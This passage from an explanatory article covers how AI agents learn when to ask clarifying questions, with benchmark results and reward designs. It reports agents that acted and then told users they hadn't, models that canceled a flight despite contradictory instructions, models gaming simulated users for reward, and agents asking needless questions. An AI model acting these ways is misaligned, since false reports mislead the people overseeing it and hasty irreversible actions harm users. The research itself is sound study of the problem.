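Part of the rise may come from changes in how Scale Labs runs the test. Opus 4.6 now scores 38.33, up from 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 35, up from 20. The fairest estimate of progress is therefore a rise from 38 to 80, which is still very large. Developers could also have trained on the tasks or similar ones, since two thirds of them are public.

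Each task requires the agent to resolve every gap, but gives it three attempts, so a score of 80 does not mean that a user can rely on the agent to ask four times out of five. The table below shows the combined effect of these two rules for a task with four gaps, assuming that the agent makes no other mistakes and finds each gap independently of the others and of earlier attempts.

| Chance of finding each gap | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of three |
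|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 34% |
| 80% | 41% | 79% |
| 90% | 66% | 96% |

An agent could thus score 79 while missing one gap in five and failing most individual attempts. But an agent probably tends to miss the same gaps each time, so its single-attempt success rate would be somewhat closer to its score. The calculation also helps explain how scores could rise so fast, since finding 80% of gaps instead of 60% more than doubles the score.

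The ranking also doesn't account for needless questions, so Muse Wonder may have ranked first by asking four careful questions per task or by asking forty. A customer choosing a model would need its Ask-F1, or preferably its precision and recall, before treating the score as evidence of good judgment.

### Pairing cases for acting and holding back

All the tasks in HiL-Bench have gaps, so it doesn't test whether an agent can recognize a complete request. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both when to act and when to hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change to the instruction, the tools or the data. The agent should do the work in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, and it gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always holds back therefore scores zero, and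 one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

The 17 models, all from before the summer of 2026, got 45.7% of the pairs right on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should act but held back in only 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. If these two abilities were unrelated, models would get both cases in a pair right about 47.6% of the time (0.806 × 0.591), which is close to the actual average. This suggests that being able to do a task didn't help a model notice when not to do it.

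For ambiguous requests, the best model got 53.3% of the pairs right. Models did much better when a tool was missing, probably because a missing tool is easier to notice than a second way to read a request.

Models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of cases that involved such actions and 61.8% of those that called only for a report. By the cost formula, they should have been much more reluctant to act in the first group, because *L* is larger. Seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the cases where an agent should have held back, it took the action or delivered the report, then told the user it hadn't. A designer who checks only the agent's final message would count these cases as successes, so Liu and colleagues also check the record of its actions.

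### Rewarding questions about real gaps

Most newer training methods use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. What the model learns about asking depends on how the program scores a question.

Trinh and colleagues turned Ask-F1 into such a score, because the original gives a single number at the end and doesn't tell the model which question was good. Their version works as follows:

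1. Each question about an unresolved gap earns 0.3 points.
2. Each irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1 points.
3. At the end, the agent earns the share of all gaps that it found.

With four gaps, an agent that asks three good questions and two irrelevant ones gets 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45 points. An agent that never asks gets zero, and one that finds all four gaps but asks 50 questions gets 1.2 − 4.6 + 1 = −2.4.

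With these numbers and four gaps, a good question earns 0.3 points plus a quarter of a point at the end, or 0.55 in total, and a bad one loses 0.1. The model gains on average by asking whenever the question has more than a 15% chance of being about a real gap, so it can gain even if five of its six questions are useless. That may suit an agent repairing important software, but a designer with impatient users should raise the penalty. Designers can derive the right values from the same estimates of *c* and *L* that they use for any other threshold.

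The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others of each kind. After training, it found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and one trained only on software tasks improved on database tasks, which suggests that the models learned something general about noticing gaps. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because there were only 30 test tasks of each kind.

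### Rewarding questions by their answers

That method needs a list of every gap. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, introduced CIGAsk, which needs only the correct final answer and a label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear. In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's tax figure from a table that lists it for both 2018 and 2019. The training goes through these steps:

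1. The model either answers or asks a question, and a simulated user who knows the intended year replies.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply and once without it.
3. The question earns a reward proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.
4. The model gives its final answer and earns up to 1 point for its accuracy.
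5. It gains 0.3 points if it asked about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it failed to ask about one or asked about a clear one.

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 without the reply and 0.90 with it, the log-ratio is ln(0.90/0.40) = ln 2.25 = 0.81. The method limits this value to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the question earns 0.24 points. The next table compares this exchange with two others, also using invented probabilities.

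| Question and reply | Without the reply | With the reply | Log-ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which period?" – "2019" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| "Could you provide more context?" – the user repeats the request | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| A confusing question – a reply that points to 2018 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.69, limited to −0.5 | −0.15 |

The frozen copy matters because if the model judged its own questions, the measure would change as the model learned. When the researchers tried this, the final answers were much worse.

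The test of CIGAsk used 1,952 questions about financial tables and texts. The accuracy score in the table measures the overlap between the model's words and the correct answer, where 1 is perfect. The first row shows the same model after training on example conversations but before reinforcement learning.

| Training | Accuracy | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
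| Example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Without the bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the log-ratio | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Full method | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Training on good examples alone did not get the model to ask any questions. The bonus had the largest effect on how often it asked, and the log-ratio made its questions more useful. On a set of mostly ambiguous trivia questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 10.9% to 51.1%.

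Only about 16% of the financial questions are ambiguous, so asking about 26% of the clear ones leads to many needless questions. Out of 1,000 requests, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so 61% of its questions would be needless. It asked less often on two sets of general questions it hadn't trained on, requesting clarification for 5.6% and 9.4% of them.

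The log-ratio also differs from the value of information. A reply that raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 5% has a log-ratio of 1.61, and one that raises it from 50% to 95% has a log-ratio of 0.64. The question that prompts the first reply gets two and a half times the reward, although it prevents 4 wrong answers in 100 and the other prevents 45. The reward would be closer to what a user gains if it were the difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by the harm from a wrong answer.

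Other methods also consider whether the user can answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that missing error messages hurt coding agents more than other missing details. They also examined which questions a user could answer. A person who reports a fault can usually say what address appears in an error message but not which part of the program's internal logic failed. They trained a small model, CLARITI, by rewarding questions that were both relevant and answerable. An agent that used CLARITI's questions solved about as many problems as one that used GPT-5's, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The researchers treated a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer, which only roughly indicates what a real user knows.

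### What simulated users leave out

All of these training methods use simulated users, and a model can learn to exploit their habits. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a reward similar to CIGAsk's for agents that handle customers' orders and flights. If the simulated user reveals the whole goal in reply to a vague question, the model gets a high reward without learning to ask anything specific, so they made the user reveal information only in reply to a specific, relevant question. The trained model raised agents' success by 3.7% on average. In one comparison, a reward based on another language model's ratings of the questions lowered average success from 15.4% to 13.2%, a difference of only a few tasks.

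A strict simulated user still gives correct answers, whereas real people sometimes don't. In HiL-Bench, *e* is effectively zero. If 2% of answers were wrong, an agent that needed four answers would get four correct ones 92% of the time. If 15% were wrong, about the rate in the product-search experiment described earlier, this would fall to 52%. An agent trained on perfect answers also has no reason to learn to check a surprising one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested CIGAsk with noisy or human replies.

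Simulated users don't tire either. Twenty tasks from HiL-Bench contain about 75 gaps, so an agent with a perfect Ask-F1 would ask at least that many questions if each resolved one gap. A simulated user answers the last question as carefully as the first, but the evidence on prompts and warnings suggests that a person would by then be clicking through the questions or have switched them off. The tests can show that an agent notices gaps and asks about them clearly, but not how many of its questions are worth a person's time.

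People also reveal what they want gradually. In *SWE-Interact*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) modeled a simulated user on thousands of messages from real coding sessions. This user starts with a short, vague request, inspects the agent's work and adds requirements one at a time. The two best models solved about half of the 75 tasks with complete instructions and about a quarter with this user. Most of the failures came from faulty code and forgotten requirements, so better questions would have prevented only some of them.

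The result also depended on the simulated user's personality. With a more neutral user, who explained the requirements when asked, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks instead of 22.7%. About 12% of the reasons for failure that the researchers recorded were that the simulated user had never mentioned something the agent needed. Even this user doesn't really change its mind, because its final goal is fixed before the conversation starts.

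Finally, a real user may not know the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project itself. In their main example, a shop's payments keep timing out, and the owner asks for a program that retries them. The records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so retrying them would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking how many times to retry wouldn't reveal it. The agent has to find it in the records and tell the owner. In a benchmark of such tasks, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they got the owner's partial instruction instead of a complete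 one.

A team can make its simulated user less ideal by having it answer wrongly at a measured rate, reply "I don't know" to questions real users can't answer, and stop replying after a certain number of questions. But the team has to measure these behaviors in logs of real users, and measure them again after training.
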